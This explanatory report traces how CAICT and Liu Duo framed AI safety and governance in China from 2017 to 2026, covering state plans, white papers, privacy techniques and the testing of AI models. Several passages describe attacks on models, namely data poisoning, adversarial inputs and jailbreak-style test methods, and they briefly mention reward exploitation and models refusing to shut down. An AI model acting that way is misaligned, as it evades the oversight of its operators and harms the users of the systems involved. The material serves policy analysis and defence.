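# How Liu Duo and CAICT frame AI safety and governance in China

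## Liu Duo, CAICT and China's AI policy of 2017 and 2019

Liu Duo is a Chinese official who ran the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, and later became a vice mayor of Shanghai. CAICT does research, testing and standards work on telecommunications and artificial intelligence, and its papers are among the main sources outsiders have on how Chinese officials think about AI risk. Liu, CAICT and the Chinese state share the position that China should develop AI and keep it safe at the same time, with equal weight on both. Neither Liu nor CAICT invented this position, which Chinese leaders first applied to the internet. The State Council, China's cabinet, then built its 2017 AI plan around a similar pairing, and a committee under the science ministry did the same in its 2019 principles.

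### Liu Duo's career

Liu, born in April 1966, is a Communist Party member with master's degrees in science and in management, according to the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Vice Mayor* page. She was president of CAICT in the late 2010s, and Yu Xiaohui succeeded her. The city's profiles omit her years at CAICT, although foreign readers are most likely to know her from that role.

Liu's work in Shanghai was broad, and AI was at most a part of it. An undated profile from the Shanghai Municipal People's Government lists science and technology, the environment, the city's project to become a centre of innovation, and the directorship of the Zhangjiang high-tech park. The *Vice Mayor* page adds culture, tourism, data management and the city's digital transformation. Neither profile mentions AI by name. Liu probably took on tourism in the summer of 2022. The municipal government's *上海市人民政府关于刘多等同志职务任免的通知*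 (2022), a notice of appointments dated 5 July, made her head of the city's tourism leading group and of the committee that runs the Sheshan resort.

On 26 September 2025, the standing committee of Shanghai's legislature removed Liu as vice mayor, according to GMT8 Press' *The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress Standing Committee voted on and passed relevant…* (2025). It removed three heads of city departments in the same session. The report does not include a reason for Liu's removal or her next job. By June 2026, the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Municipal Government Leaders* page listed eight vice mayors, not including Liu.

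### What CAICT is

CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecommunications and much of Chinese industry. CAICT began in 1957 as a research institute for posts and telecommunications and took its present name in 2014. Before it took up AI, its laboratories were already testing phones and network equipment, and its engineers were helping to write technical standards. Its AI work also consists of research, standards and tests.

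The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for Chinese bodies doing the work that the American and British governments had given to their AI safety institutes. In *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, it named CAICT as one of the five most promising and recommended it specifically as a partner on evaluations. CAICT runs a testing platform called Fangsheng, which checks the output of AI models for such things as gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". The last of these would be unusual in most Western safety tests.

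CAICT also has access to companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body founded in 2017, whose secretariat it houses. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* concludes that this role likely gives CAICT a high degree of influence over Chinese AI firms. The word "likely" is fair, since leading an alliance shows access but doesn't prove that a company changed a product because CAICT wanted it to.

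CAICT has no power to make rules. In China the national legislature passes laws, the State Council issues regulations and ministries issue rules. CAICT's white papers are not legally binding, but they matter because the people who write them also advise the ministry and help draft its standards. The ideas in a white paper have therefore often already circulated among policymakers. Some of those ideas never become policy, so a CAICT paper is better evidence of what officials are considering than of what the state has decided.

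### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and a translator has to choose. One heading in the State Council's 2017 plan for AI shows what hangs on the choice. It can go into English in two ways:

- Establish an AI *security* supervision and evaluation system.
- Establish an AI *safety* supervision and evaluation system.

The Chinese word in the heading can be translated as "security" or "safety". "Security" suggests guarding against hackers, spies and leaks, while "safety" suggests checking that a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of China specialists, uses "security". But the passage under the heading covers state secrets and cyberattacks as well as ethics, employment and how far people can interpret an AI system, so either word alone loses part of the meaning. Elsewhere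 in the plan, the translation uses both "safe, reliable, and controllable" and "secure and controllable", with "safe" and "secure" standing for the same Chinese word.

Chinese scholars also face this problem when they publish in English. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) uses "safety" for *anquan* in its keywords, but in the title of a law it cites, the same two characters are translated as the "security" in "Cybersecurity". An English reader who sees only one of the two words can easily mistake a Chinese text about both hacking and accidents for a text about only one of them.

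### How the formula came from internet policy

The formula is *fazhan yu anquan bingzhong* (发展与安全并重), "equal weight to development and *anquan*". Its parts are older than China's AI policy. In a 2010 white paper on the internet, the Chinese government described its basic policy as active use, scientific development, administration by law and ensured security. In February 2014 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told a new party group on internet affairs that cybersecurity and the spread of information technology were two wings of one body and two wheels of one drive. In April 2016 he said that security is the precondition of development, development is the guarantee of security, and the two should advance together.

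The idea became law later that year, when the national legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law on 7 November 2016. The law took effect on 1 June 2017. Under Article 3, the state gives equal weight to cybersecurity and to the development of information technology, and the four phrases of 2010 follow in the same article. Security comes first in the law, but development comes first in the later AI version, as in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The word order alone may not mean much, but putting development first fits the tone of the AI documents, which usually open with growth.

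The formula has no rule for when the two aims conflict. If a new model would help industry but might also be dangerous, "equal weight" does not settle whether to release it. Xi's 2016 version presents the two aims as supporting each other, which leaves the question unanswered. They often do support each other, since people will not buy unsafe cars, for example. But this idea is least helpful in the cases that concern people worried about very dangerous AI, where the safe choice might be to build something later or not at all.

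### The State Council's plan of 2017

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It is primarily a plan for growth. DigiChina's text has three deadlines, each with sums of money attached.

| Deadline | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules and *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
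| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB | First system of laws, norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB | More complete laws, norms and policies |

The last column has no numbers. An official could check in 2025 whether the core industry had passed 400 billion RMB, but the plan contains no criterion for judging the ability to assess and control AI.

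The plan's main statement on risk comes early, in its account of China's strategic situation. There the State Council described AI as a disruptive technology that could change the structure of employment, unsettle legal and social theories, violate privacy and create problems in international relations. It then said that, while vigorously developing AI, China must take the possible risks seriously and "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". In a later passage, it similarly said that the government should coordinate its encouragement of development with reasonable regulation, because AI has both technological and social attributes. Wu and colleagues chose this later passage to represent the plan in their survey of Chinese AI ethics.

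More detail comes in part V, on what the State Council called guarantee measures. Its section on supervision sets out several jobs for the state:

- study how AI affects national security and the protection of secrets, and build an early-warning system;
- supervise both the design of AI and its use, from the algorithm to the finished product;
- punish abuse of data, violations of privacy and breaches of ethics;
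- evaluate AI systems for complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability and economic impact;
- develop test methods and indicators, and build a test platform that works across different fields.

The section also prioritizes employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Mass death and permanent loss of human control are not among these priorities. The closest reference to them is probably in the section on laws and ethics, where the State Council promised to study "robot alienation" with other countries as a common international problem. The phrase suggests machines that drift away from their makers' purposes, but the passage does not define it.

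In the plan, *anquan* also covers the use of AI for security. The State Council wanted AI for national defence and for public security, including intelligent monitoring, biometric identification and police products. It also expected AI to track "group cognition and psychological changes" to keep society stable. Much of the plan's material on *anquan* is therefore about what AI can do for state security, and only some of it is about protecting people from AI.

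### The eight principles of 2019

In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up a national committee on AI governance. As Wu and colleagues record, the committee issued its *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, with the subtitle "Developing Responsible Artificial Intelligence", that June. The date was 17 June, and the chair was Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University. The committee belonged to a different ministry from CAICT's. Its eight principles are:

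1. **Harmony and friendliness:** AI should serve human welfare and shared values, and nobody should misuse it.
2. **Fairness and justice:** developers should remove bias from data and algorithms.
3. **Inclusion and sharing:** AI should help weaker regions and groups, without monopolies over data and platforms.
4. **Respect for privacy:** people have a right to know about and choose the use of their data, and can withdraw consent.
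5. **Safe and controllable:** AI systems should be reliable and open to inspection.
6. **Shared responsibility:** developers, users and others each answer for their part.
7. **Open collaboration:** disciplines, organisations and countries should work together.
8. **Agile governance:** rules should keep pace with the technology.

The phrase used for the fifth principle, *anquan kekong* (安全可控), had already appeared in Article 25 of China's National Security Law of 2015, which applied it to core network technology, critical infrastructure and data. The worry there is largely about who holds the technology, and whether a foreign supplier or government could cut it off or misuse it. The committee used the phrase for a property of the AI system itself. It wanted systems to withstand interference and to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and in time auditable and traceable.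 It also wanted China to build the capacity to assess and manage their safety. "Controllable" can therefore mean that China controls the technology or that people control the machine, and readers have to work out which from the context.

Controllability was also not a standard item in ethics codes at the time. Wu and colleagues describe how researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence compared more than twenty sets of AI principles and found that they shared the words privacy, confidentiality, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness. The Chinese internet company Tencent, however, had included "controllable" among its four principles in 2018. The European Union's expert group covered similar ground in April 2019 under the name "human agency and oversight", so the contrast with Europe is smaller than these examples suggest.

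The word "agile" in "agile governance" comes from software development, where teams release early versions and correct them as they go. The committee meant that officials should let AI develop, look for risks as they appear and deal with them promptly, throughout the life of a product. This puts the formula of equal weight into practice. The approach suits harms that appear early and can be repaired, such as a biased lending model, much better than it suits irreversible ones. The committee seems to have partly recognized this, because the same principle includes continued research on the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future. That clause goes further than the 2017 plan, though the committee set no method or deadline for the research and named no institution to do it.

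### The work left for an institute like CAICT

Under both texts, somebody still has to check whether a given AI system is safe and controllable. Wu and colleagues sorted the techniques needed for this into four groups. Testing compares a system's inputs with its outputs. Verification tries to prove mathematically that the system will behave within set limits. Explanation makes its inner workings understandable, and provenance records its data, algorithms and decisions so that an auditor can later trace who was responsible. They judged these techniques still too immature for wide commercial use. Tiny changes to an image could make a neural network overlook a pedestrian, and proving even simple properties of such a network was computationally very hard. They also warned that a system trained by rewards could exploit flaws in the reward and so escape its moral constraints, which is a small,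 technical version of the problem of control.

The sections of the 2017 plan on standards and supervision come closest to describing CAICT's job. In the standards section, the State Council called for technical standards for network security and privacy, among other things, and wanted Chinese companies to lead international ones. In the supervision section, it called for test methods, a shared test platform, security certification and assessments of how AI products perform. The plan also offers support to industry alliances, the kind of body AIIA became a few months later. Following the fifth of the 2019 principles requires the same testing capacity, and following the eighth requires people to monitor the technology continuously and report on new risks.

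The sections on standards and supervision do not name an institute, and CAICT was not the only candidate. The TC260 committee writes China's cybersecurity standards, and a national group for AI standardisation had published its own report on ethical risks by April 2019. But CAICT already did most of these jobs for telecommunications, under the ministry responsible for the industry, which gave it an advantage. From 2018 it published white papers on AI and *anquan*, in which it began to explain what control and data security should mean in practice.

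## What Liu Duo and CAICT said about control and data security, 2018 to 2022

There is no known dated speech or article by Liu Duo on AI and security, so the positions below belong to CAICT, the institute she led. CAICT set them out in four white papers. It published the 2018 paper on AI security and the August 2019 paper on AI and data security while Liu was president. It probably published the July 2021 paper on trustworthy AI and the April 2022 paper on AI in general under her successor, Yu Xiaohui. Even the first two are weak evidence of her own views. The 2019 paper carries the name of CAICT's Security Research Institute and refers to its writers only as "the project team".

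### The 2018 paper and control over technology

DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) contains long excerpts of the 2018 paper in English. CAICT divided AI security into risks, applications and management, and named six kinds of risk. Four belong to cyberspace: insecure networks and software, insecure data, flawed algorithms and harmful content. The fifth is risk to society, mainly through unemployment, but also through effects on ethics and possibly on personal safety. The sixth is risk to national security, specifically in military operations and public opinion.

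The applications are uses of AI for security, as in the 2017 plan. They include detecting intrusions and preventing data leaks, but also censorship and monitoring public opinion. The framework therefore counts a filter that removes forbidden posts as AI security.

In the 2018 paper, "controllable" mostly refers to who controls the technology. CAICT described Chinese AI as an inverted triangle, with many applications on a thin base of fundamental research. It recommended "secure and controllable development" of sensors, chips and basic algorithms to end what it called a "stranglehold" on the foundations of Chinese AI. In another passage, it wanted regulators to keep new technology's effects on society "within the controllable range" while giving industry room to mature.

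Neither use is about whether an operator can stop a running system. Domestic supply does help with one safety problem, since a country cannot rule out a back door in an imported component it is unable to inspect. But a model can misbehave whether it runs on Chinese or American chips.

The 2018 recommendations also differ slightly from the formula of equal weight, since CAICT made faster innovation "the main line" and gave law and ethics the role of a safeguard. Its practical proposals on early warning, testing and certification closely follow the supervision section of the 2017 plan. It added proposals for clearer liability for accidents and a law on personal information that would borrow from the European Union's data protection regulation. CAICT also wanted to make AI more consistent with human values and avoid an arms race between countries, but gave each aim only a few words.

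### Eleven risks to data

CAICT's 2019 *人工智能数据安全白皮书* ("AI Data Security White Paper") has a narrower title but is much more detailed. CAICT sorted the risks by AI's role in them. The AI system itself may be harmed, its use may cause the harm, or AI may worsen an existing governance problem.

| Part played by AI | Risk | Case or example from CAICT |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Poisoned training data | A self-driving car breaks traffic rules or crashes |
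| Victim | Abnormal data during operation | A printed pattern defeats AI video surveillance |
| Victim | Recovery of data from a model | An attacker learns whether a record was in the training set |
| Victim | Flaws in open-source frameworks | Security holes in TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch |
| Cause | Excessive collection | A face-recognition company exposed data on over 2.5 million people |
| Cause | Bias and discrimination | A credit system misjudged immigrants with weak English |
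| Cause | Misuse of data | Apps charge different customers different prices |
| Cause | Theft with the help of AI | Criminals used AI to get past image tests meant to stop bots |
| Cause | Deepfakes | A fake video of Mark Zuckerberg spread in June 2019 |
| Aggravating factor | Disputed ownership | Huawei and Tencent quarrelled over user data |
| Aggravating factor | Illegal transfer across borders | A US law of 2018 reaches data that companies store abroad |

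An attacker can poison a system by adding false samples to its training set, which shifts a classifier's boundary so that it accepts, for example, a malicious program as harmless. An attacker can also poison a running system by abusing the feedback it collects from users. CAICT wrote that false information could also induce autonomous weapons to start up or attack, with "devastating" (毁灭性) risk. This is the closest the 2019 paper comes to discussing catastrophic risk, and the danger it describes comes from a human enemy feeding the weapons false information.

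CAICT attributed the risk from abnormal data to models learning correlations in their training data rather than causes. Someone can therefore make a model give a confident wrong answer by changing its input in ways too small for a person to notice. Such errors can also happen without an attacker, and CAICT cited a fatal crash in which Tesla's automated driving system failed to recognise a white truck against a blue sky.

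CAICT's data security category is so broad that it includes a car crash. Almost any failure of a trained system involves data, so almost any failure could be included. This approach has a practical advantage, because inspectors can examine a data set more easily than a neural network. But none of the eleven risks covers a system that has sound, lawfully collected data and pursues the wrong goal. Wu and colleagues raised that problem a year later when they warned about flawed rewards.

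### AI as a guard for data

CAICT also presented AI as a way to protect data. Software can sort files by sensitivity, hide personal details before anyone shares a file, spot unusual traffic on a network and trace a leak to its source. CAICT reported that its own detector of pornographic, terrorist and violent content was more than 97% accurate and ran 110 times as fast as the traditional method. It said its anti-fraud tools recognised 95% of fraudulent websites, 90% of fraudulent accounts and 92% of fake apps.

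Such figures are hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. Suppose that one post in a thousand is illegal and that a detector is right 97% of the time on both legal and illegal posts. Among a million posts, it would catch 970 of the 1,000 illegal ones but also flag 29,970 legal ones, so about 97% of the flagged posts would be legal. CAICT did not publish the numbers needed to calculate this share for its own detector.

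It did acknowledge other limits. Some attacks on a single target are unique and leave too few examples for a model to learn from, so older defences still work better against them. CAICT also judged that China had concentrated on using AI for security, while research on the data risks of AI itself lagged. This was fairly direct criticism from a state institute, and it also applies to the balance of the 2017 plan.

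### Remedies and the formula of equal weight

CAICT opened its 2019 recommendations with the phrase *fazhan yu anquan bingzhong* (equal emphasis on development and security) and tried to show how the two aims could support each other. It said that government and industry should open up more data, and that regulated markets should let companies exchange it safely. It expected better data to reduce bias and better protection to let more data circulate.

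This argument works for some cases. CAICT observed that internet data mostly reflects young and middle-aged users in China's richer regions and misses many people who are old, poor or living in remote areas. More data about these groups would probably make a model fairer to them. But collecting it would also expose them to excessive collection, the first harm in CAICT's second class. CAICT's argument, like the formula, doesn't resolve such conflicts.

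The other remedies are more concrete:

- laws on data security and personal information, with accountability for companies and redress for victims;
- inspections and penalties for excessive collection, discrimination and misuse;
- a platform on which industry bodies or other third parties test AI products;
- standards for data security, and a larger Chinese role in writing international ones;
- Chinese open-source frameworks with protections for data built in;
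- research on techniques that need less data or expose less of it.

Both laws CAICT wanted were in force by November 2021. CAICT's influence on them is hard to measure because the state was already drafting both in 2019.

CAICT quoted the 2017 plan's call for public data sets as well as its call for privacy protection and tougher penalties for abuse. In the sentence CAICT quoted on privacy, the State Council said its purpose was to supply AI research and applications with "massive data" (海量数据). CAICT gave the same reason in its own proposal for testing. In this account, privacy is worth protecting partly because people will give more data to a company they trust.

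CAICT used the privacy principle from the 2019 principles, which were then only two months old. It thought such principles had so far had little social influence, because most were recent and public attitudes to personal data varied widely.

### Federated learning and differential privacy

Two of the techniques in the 2019 paper became central to CAICT's later work on trustworthy AI. The first is federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place:

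1. A server sends the current model to phones, hospitals or other participants.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data.
3. Each sends back the changes to the model and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and starts again.

For example, if one hospital has 900 records and another has 100, their changes count for 90% and 10% of the average. CAICT cited the examples of Google's phone keyboard and the Chinese bank WeBank, whose AI team released FATE, an open-source federated learning framework, in June 2019.

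CAICT overstated the method's privacy protection when it wrote that the method updates a model without leaking users' personal data. The changes a participant sends back depend on its data and can reveal some of it. For example, if a phone's update alters the model's entry for a rare surname, the server can guess that the owner typed that name.

Differential privacy, the second technique, deals with leaks of this kind by adding random noise. Let D be a data set that contains a certain person's record, and let D′ be the same data set without it. Let M be the process that turns data into an output, such as a statistic or a trained model. M has differential privacy at level ε if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

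Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.105, so a result with a 10% probability without the person's record has a probability of at most about 11.05% with it. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether the record was there, which is what the attacker in CAICT's third risk wants to find out.

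Publishing the number of patients with a disease is a simple case. One person changes the count by at most one. For ε = 0.1, a standard method adds noise with an average size of ten, so the published number looks much the same whether or not any one person is included. That noise hardly matters in a group of 10,000 patients, but it may obscure the count in a group of 20, so strong privacy can make figures for small groups less accurate.

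The protection also weakens with repeated releases about the same people. Ten such releases can add up to ε = 1, which raises the factor to about 2.72 and the bound in the example from 11.05% to about 27%. CAICT wrote in 2019 that the noise ensures the confidentiality of a particular user, but the degree of confidentiality depends on ε and the number of releases, and CAICT proposed no value for ε.

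The inequality limits leaks but does not constrain what a system will do. It has no term for harm, for a goal or for obedience to an operator. A lending model with excellent differential privacy can still reject everyone from a poor district, and a robot trained in the same way can still ignore a command to stop. A system can have data security in this sense without controllability, and vice versa.

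### Trustworthy AI in 2021

CAICT wrote its third paper with JD Explore Academy, a think tank under the e-commerce company JD. The paper came out on 9 July 2021, according to *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers* by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He (2021) reported in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* that CAICT released it during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

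The preface to CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contains five requirements:

1. AI should be reliable and controllable.
2. It should be transparent and explainable.
3. It should protect privacy and data.
4. Responsibility for it should be clear.
5. It should respect diversity and be tolerant of difference.

These largely match five of the eight principles from 2019. The other three, on harmony, open collaboration and agile governance, are harder to test in a product. Leaving them out fits the paper's purpose, which was to turn abstract principles into things a company could build and an evaluator could check.

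However, the preface cites Xi Jinping and the G20 countries for authority. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China must ensure the "security, reliability, and controllability" of AI, much the same wording as in the 2017 plan. The G20 adopted its own AI principles in June 2019. The two references allowed CAICT to present trustworthy AI as both party policy and international consensus.

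The first requirement includes controllability, but CAICT and JD named stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues. Engineers had at least some methods for these, which CAICT described in more detail the following year. For stability, Huawei and Baidu were developing tests that look for inputs on which a system fails. For explainability, researchers displayed a model's intermediate states, traced the influence of its training data, identified the features behind a prediction or imitated a small part of the model with a simpler one. CAICT considered this work at an early stage. For fairness, developers could fill gaps in a data set and add a measure of fairness to the algorithm. Federated learning and differential privacy addressed the third requirement.

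According to CSET's summary, the authors recommended these two privacy techniques to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks. The techniques help against attacks that extract data. Federated learning is less helpful against poisoning and may make it easier, since the server cannot inspect each participant's training data.

The policy proposals include commercial insurance for AI and more legislation on trustworthy AI. Insurance could compensate an injured person even if the developer has no money, and it could give insurers a reason to demand tests before they offer cover. It works best for frequent, limited losses, such as minor accidents with delivery robots, because an insurer cannot set a sensible price for a harm that has never happened or pay for one that would bankrupt it.

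The 2021 paper also recommended a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. This was much weaker than a call to stop. CAICT's statements on the subject varied. In 2018 it wanted international cooperation to help AI move "from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence". In April 2022 it called large models that combine text, images and speech a useful exploration (有益探索) on the way to more general AI. Different teams may have written the three passages, so they don't necessarily show CAICT changing its mind twice, but they do suggest that the caution of 2021 was not yet a settled position.

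### Degrees of autonomy in 2022

In the preface to its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)*, CAICT names technological innovation, engineering practice, and "trustworthiness and safety" as the three directions for future AI. This is a version of the old formula, with two directions for development and one for *anquan*. In the Chinese text, *人工智能白皮书（2022年）*, CAICT admits that technology and industry were developing faster than regulation.

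Its survey of Chinese governance lists the 2019 principles and a newer set of norms from the same national committee, the *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021). The committee issued the norms on 25 September 2021 to carry out the 2017 plan and set out the 2019 principles in more detail. One of their six basic requirements is that AI be "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), which combines the state's older word, "controllable", with "trustworthy", the word CAICT had been promoting.

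CAICT's most original proposal on control was a way to classify AI systems. It used two scales:

- **Autonomy:** systems that assist people, systems in which people and machines work together, and fully autonomous systems.
- **Risk:** medium-to-low, high and very high, according to a system's importance and the harm it could do.

The two scales give nine classes. A driverless taxi and a program that advises a doctor might both be high-risk, for example, but they would have different degrees of autonomy. CAICT thought this system was better than the draft laws of the European Union and the United States, and better than China's own guidance on algorithms. In its view, those texts either only required classification or listed typical systems, without principles for sorting new ones. The criticism is reasonable, but CAICT's proposal has a similar gap. It sets no threshold between high and very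 high risk, and no extra safeguards for a system that is both fully autonomous and very high-risk.

CAICT also recognised that the requirements of trustworthy AI can conflict. Stability, fairness and explainability sometimes support one another, but improving one may also damage another. CAICT called for a balance among them but had no method for finding it.

Testing was still small in scale. The industry alliance AIIA had published the results of its first trustworthiness evaluations of commercial AI, which covered 16 systems from 11 companies. Developers could learn from the results whether a product met AIIA's criteria, but a pass did not show that people could always stop it.

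The 2022 paper mostly describes harms on a familiar scale, such as a payment company dismissing 147 employees after an algorithm rated them unproductive, and a smart speaker telling a user to commit suicide. CAICT also cited press reports that an AI-controlled weapon had killed an Iranian nuclear scientist. The paper uses the word *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", in its discussion of liability, to refer to a dispute over Tesla cars.

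## How CAICT's account of AI risk widened, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023 CAICT still treated AI risk mostly as a reason for people to distrust products. On 29 March that year, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, CAICT's Wang (2023), in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, listed the failures behind this distrust:

- Press statistics attributed more than 90% of Tesla accidents to "loss of control", which cast doubt on the cars' driver assistance.
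- The company RealAI unlocked 19 phones with glasses designed to fool face recognition.
- Deepfakes blurred the line between true and false.
- Models that answer questions revealed personal information.
- Users had a right to know how algorithms treated them, but the algorithms were opaque.

Only the fourth item has much to do with chatbots. Wang proposed applying the five requirements from the 2021 white paper across a product's design, testing and operation, and complained that "empty talk" about trustworthy AI was not enough. Some face-recognition apps photographed users' whole bodies without telling them, and experts advised people to get dressed before using them.

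### The 2023 Initiative

In October 2023 Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China asked all countries to give equal weight to development and *anquan*. The formula came from China's domestic internet policy, but both terms now had a diplomatic meaning as well. China claimed that every country had an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that cut off supplies, presumably with American chip controls in mind. It included sovereignty in *anquan*, and objected to countries using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in each other's affairs.

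China also called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The Initiative links this to making AI more explainable and predictable, and to a system for testing and grading risks, but it does not describe how control might fail.

### CAICT's four steps of December 2024

CAICT turned these general aims into a procedure for companies in its *人工智能风险治理报告（2024年）* ("AI Risk Governance Report"). It argued that industry had to do more because laws take years to write, products cross borders, and no single firm sees the whole chain from training data to finished application. The procedure has four steps:

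1. **System governance.** A company sets up a responsible team, trains its staff, writes emergency plans and vets its suppliers.
2. **Risk identification.** It looks for faults in data, models, software and infrastructure, and for harms from use. A red team attacks the system and a blue team defends it.
3. **Risk assessment.** It estimates how likely each harm is and how much damage it would do, then compares the severity with what people will accept. Risks far above that level get high priority.
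4. **Risk response.** It avoids, reduces, insures against or accepts each risk, and checks what risk remains before deployment.

CAICT's options included avoidance, which can mean postponing or cancelling a system. It recommended avoidance for a high-priority risk that has a large effect on a particular use and no prospect of being fixed soon.

The third step works well for ordinary business risks. CAICT wanted companies to estimate the potential loss from each risk, and the usual way is to multiply its probability by its cost. If a data leak has a 10% chance of happening in a year and would cost 5 million RMB, the expected loss is 500,000 RMB. A filter that halves the chance saves 250,000 RMB a year on average, so it is worth buying at 100,000 RMB.

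Nobody has a reliable probability of an AI-assisted biological attack to use in this calculation. In January 2026, CAICT acknowledged in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* ("AI Safety Governance Research Report") that the probability of such events is hard to calculate. A company following the four steps could therefore identify the risk but have no sound way to rank it.

The 2024 report is nevertheless broader than anything CAICT had published on the subject by 2022. The report divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those derived from its use, and grouped the second kind by whether they affect individuals and organisations, society, or all of humanity. Under risks to humanity, it listed energy use and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. As evidence of the weapons risk, it reported that OpenAI had found the "highest level" of such risk in its o1 model. OpenAI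 had actually rated the risk "medium", which was the highest rating it had given any model at the time.

### Voluntary commitments by Chinese companies

Also in December 2024, CAICT drafted and published a set of AI safety commitments through the industry alliance AIIA. They cover risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research on frontier safety, meaning the safety of the most capable systems. DeepSeek was one of the first signatories. The International AI Safety Report 2026 counted 17 Chinese companies that had signed, according to China Daily, and CAICT counted 22 by January 2026.

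At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of a broader version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state research institute. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that work on AI safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) observe that the network is not set up to test frontier models itself.

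The CnAISDA text has seven commitments. Companies promise to name a person responsible for safety, set their own risk baselines, and have specialists attack each model before its release or update. They also promise to watch for poisoned data, encrypt business data, test their infrastructure, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The new material covers international cooperation and frontier risks. The frontier clause commits companies to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk settings. It does not cover models that act against their operators.

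CAICT's 2024 report described how 16 companies at the Seoul AI summit promised to set risk thresholds and to pause development and deployment if the risk was too great. The commitments in the Chinese framework call for "realistic" baselines but do not require a company to pause when a model exceeds them.

CAICT planned to check compliance through disclosure and testing. In July 2025, 18 companies published a total of 43 examples of their practices, such as how they organise safety teams and respond to incidents. CAICT wrote that supervised trials and work with third parties could in future ensure that the companies' disclosures were true, which suggests that nobody was yet verifying them systematically.

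### Risk classes and test results in January 2026

CAICT kept the division into inherent and derived risks in its January 2026 safety report, but each class had grown.

| Class | Risk | Example from CAICT |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Contaminated training data | Researchers found that 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary in GPT models was polluted |
| Inherent | Models that are hard to control | Invented facts, unexpected abilities, refusal to shut down |
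| Inherent | Attacks that are easier than defence | Ordinary users get past safeguards with plain language |
| Derived | Weaknesses in agents and open-source tools | Ollama, a program for running models, left a port open without authentication |
| Derived | Harm to individuals | Parents sued OpenAI over their 16-year-old son's suicide |
| Derived | Harm to groups | Job applicants over 40 sued over Workday's hiring software |
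| Derived | Harm to society | A news platform blocked over 930,000 low-quality AI items in 2024 |

The second row shows that CAICT had broadened "controllable" to cover both hallucination, in which a model makes things up, and refusal to shut down. Because hallucination is a problem of accuracy rather than obedience, fixing it may do nothing to make a model shut down when told to.

Hallucination is also the only risk for which CAICT reported its own results. Language models hallucinated in more than 10% of outputs, and models that also handle images did so in more than 30%. The China scholar Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that all fifteen models were above 10%, though their rates varied widely.

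In the method CAICT describes, testers check factual claims against authoritative sources or standard answers, and check whether an output contradicts the user's input or the earlier conversation. The two percentages are hard to interpret without the test questions, since the same model would make more errors on harder ones. Even the lower figure matters for an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps. If each step has an independent 10% chance of error, a ten-step task has about a 65% chance of at least one error.

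Over 30 organisations take part in CAICT's wider benchmark, AI Safety Benchmark, which has more than a million test items on prohibited content, data security and social ethics. Testers combine the items with more than 20 attack methods, such as hiding a malicious instruction inside an innocent request. For models that write code, CAICT built about 15,000 more items from real open-source projects, covering nine programming languages and 13 attack methods. CAICT's January report describes the design of these tests but gives no scores.

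### Yu Xiaohui's figure of 15 to 30 percent

China Daily's *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent* (April 2026) gives a different number, attributing to CAICT the finding that mainstream language models "still have 15 to 30 percent of safety-related issues". Yu had given the figure on 25 March at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China. The translated sentence in GMT8 Press' *Yu Xiaohui, Dean of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* (2026) attributes the range to "relevant tests" but leaves out what the range measures, so it reads that the models "are about 15% to 30%".

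The most natural reading of the 15 to 30% figure is a failure rate, with a model giving unsafe answers to between 150 and 300 of every 1,000 test prompts. But China Daily's wording literally means that developers have yet to fix 15 to 30% of known problems. The figure could also be a hallucination rate. Neither report names the models or the test, or states whether the testers were trying to break the safeguards. On any reading, the figure is not the probability of a disaster and does not show that up to 30% of models are dangerous.

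### Testing and agents in 2026

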